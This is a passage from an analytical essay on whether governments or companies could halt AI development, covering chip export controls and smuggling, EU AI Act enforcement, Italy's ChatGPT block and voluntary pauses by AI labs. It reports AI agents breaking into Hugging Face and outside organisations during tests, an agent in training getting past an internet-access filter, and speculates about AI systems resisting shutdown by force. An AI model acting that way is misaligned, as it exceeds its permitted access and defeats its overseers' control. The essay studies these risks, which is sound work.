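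Prosecutors have caught some of the traffickers. In December 2025 the US Justice Department described a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, relabelling them with the name of an invented company. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people connected with the server maker Super Micro, alleging that they sent servers to China through Southeast Asia and set up dummy machines to fool auditors. If the allegation is true, inspectors have to check that servers work as well as count them.

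Some of the work moved to where the chips were. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that four engineers from a Chinese company had flown to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives to train models on Nvidia chips in a rented data centre. A licence to export a chip to Malaysia doesn't determine who may rent it there. A government could regulate rentals too, but it would need to know what customers are running, which is harder to find out than a data centre's location.

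Making its own chips is a slower way for China to get around export controls. Jeffrey Kessler, who ran US export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Chinese factories still lacked ASML's most advanced machines, which the Netherlands has never allowed the company to sell to China. Huawei had also obtained chip parts from TSMC through another company, more than two million of them by one estimate from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. That estimate shows both how much leverage a concentrated supply chain provides and how much a single front company can obtain before anyone notices.

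### A government changes its mind

The United States has been inconsistent about which chips Nvidia may sell to China. In April 2025 it required a licence for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, and Nvidia wrote off 4.5 billion dollars. By August the government had agreed to license the H20 in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. On 8 December President Trump said Nvidia could sell China the much more powerful H200 if the government received 25 per cent. On the same day, the Justice Department announced its case against the smuggling network, which had dealt in H200s. In January 2026 the government began to consider licences for the H200 case by case.

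Beijing then became the obstacle because it wanted Chinese firms to buy Chinese chips. Officials had already discouraged companies from buying the H20, and Reuters reported that in January customs officers told shipping agents the H200 couldn't come in. Beijing later appeared ready to let some large companies import the H200. Nvidia still assumed no data centre revenue from China in its August 2026 sales forecast, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA’s AI Empire Crushes Q2 Estimates As Data Center Demand Soars* (2026).

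The United States could therefore slow China's access to compute, and did so for three years, but it never cut off the supply. It relaxed the rules for ordinary reasons: a large company was losing sales, the Treasury could take a share, and some officials argued that China would otherwise learn to do without American chips. The last argument points to a dilemma, because restricting chips gives China a reason to build substitutes, while selling them gives up the advantage the restrictions were meant to protect.

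The chip controls are also a poor model for the halt people would need in these stories, because one state withheld chips from another while its own companies bought as many as they could. Two governments that wanted to slow down together could use the same four properties to check on each other, and they would have far less trouble with smuggling if neither wanted smuggled chips. But neither government has tried to limit its own compute this way, so there is no evidence yet of how well it would work.

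### Closing the European market

The European Union's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and power most chatbots. These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, test a model itself and order a provider to reduce a serious risk. It can also restrict a model's sale or make the provider withdraw it from the European market. It can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher, for breaking the rules.

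The Commission doesn't seem to have fined a provider or withdrawn a model under these powers so far, but four months would have been very quick. Under another recent law, on digital markets, it took 13 months from opening its investigations of Apple and Meta to fining them in April 2025. Providers of models that were on sale before August 2025 also have until August 2027 to comply. It is too early to tell whether the lack of fines or withdrawals is a sign of weakness or success.

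An earlier Italian case better shows what such an order can do. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there. It restored the service four weeks later, after adding privacy notices and an age check. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that Italian programmers produced about half as much on the code-sharing site GitHub in the first two working days after the block, then recovered. Searches for ways around the block rose sharply.

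OpenAI obeyed because it wanted to keep doing business in Italy, so no officer had to enter a data centre. Regulators can use market access in this way even against companies whose computers are in other countries. But they can only make a provider choose between changing a model and losing customers in Europe. The provider can still train and sell the same model elsewhere, and if it has published the model's weights (the numbers that make the model work), people who have already downloaded them can keep running it. The Act also exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so the Commission couldn't use it against the automated armies in Christiano's stories.

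### Companies that paused on their own

Two leading AI companies stopped parts of their own work in 2026 without being ordered to. OpenAI suspended some training of its latest models for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and it held back its largest planned run until 28 August (*Path to Astra*, September 2026). Anthropic paused its riskier training exercises for several weeks after discovering that its models had broken into outside organisations during tests (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, August 2026).

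OpenAI paused again in September after an agent in training got past a filter on its internet access. The company said it would stop all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI would resume training only once it was confident of additional safeguards. OpenAI also shelved a model it had planned to release in October, according to Reuters. Google announced a new leading model, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September.

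A company can therefore stop while its rivals continue, at least for a few weeks. That is mild evidence against the strongest reading of Critch's argument, in which competition leaves no room for anyone to slow down. It isn't evidence about a pause of a year or two, when customers would have time to leave and investors would start to consider replacing the management. OpenAI began releasing its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, six days after it restarted the large run, so the summer pause may have done it very little harm. The companies also paused because something had visibly gone wrong, whereas in Christiano's 2021 story the reports all look good by the time stopping is most urgent.

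### Withholding something new

In each of the three government cases, an authority withheld or threatened to withhold something a company still wanted. Texas delayed connections for buildings that were not yet running. The United States refused to sell more chips, but the ones already in China kept working. The Commission can bar a model from the market, but the provider keeps its computers. None of the three authorities ordered a large data centre to shut down while hospitals, banks and factories relied on it. When companies paused on their own, they kept existing products on sale.

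That would be a much harder test. Even a successful shutdown today wouldn't settle the argument about the later stages, when machines run and guard the buildings. In 2026 people still did this work, and the companies responded to governments through lawyers, lobbyists and applications for gas engines. The companies' behaviour can't show how AI systems would respond if they could refuse an order by force.

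The cases are relevant to the years before that. Texas and the United States found it easier to refuse something new than to keep refusing once there was money to be made, and each exemption gave companies a way around the restrictions. With the shift to on-site power, a government that wanted to shut down one of the new Texan campuses would have to send someone to close a valve on the gas pipeline, because a call to ERCOT would not cut the power.
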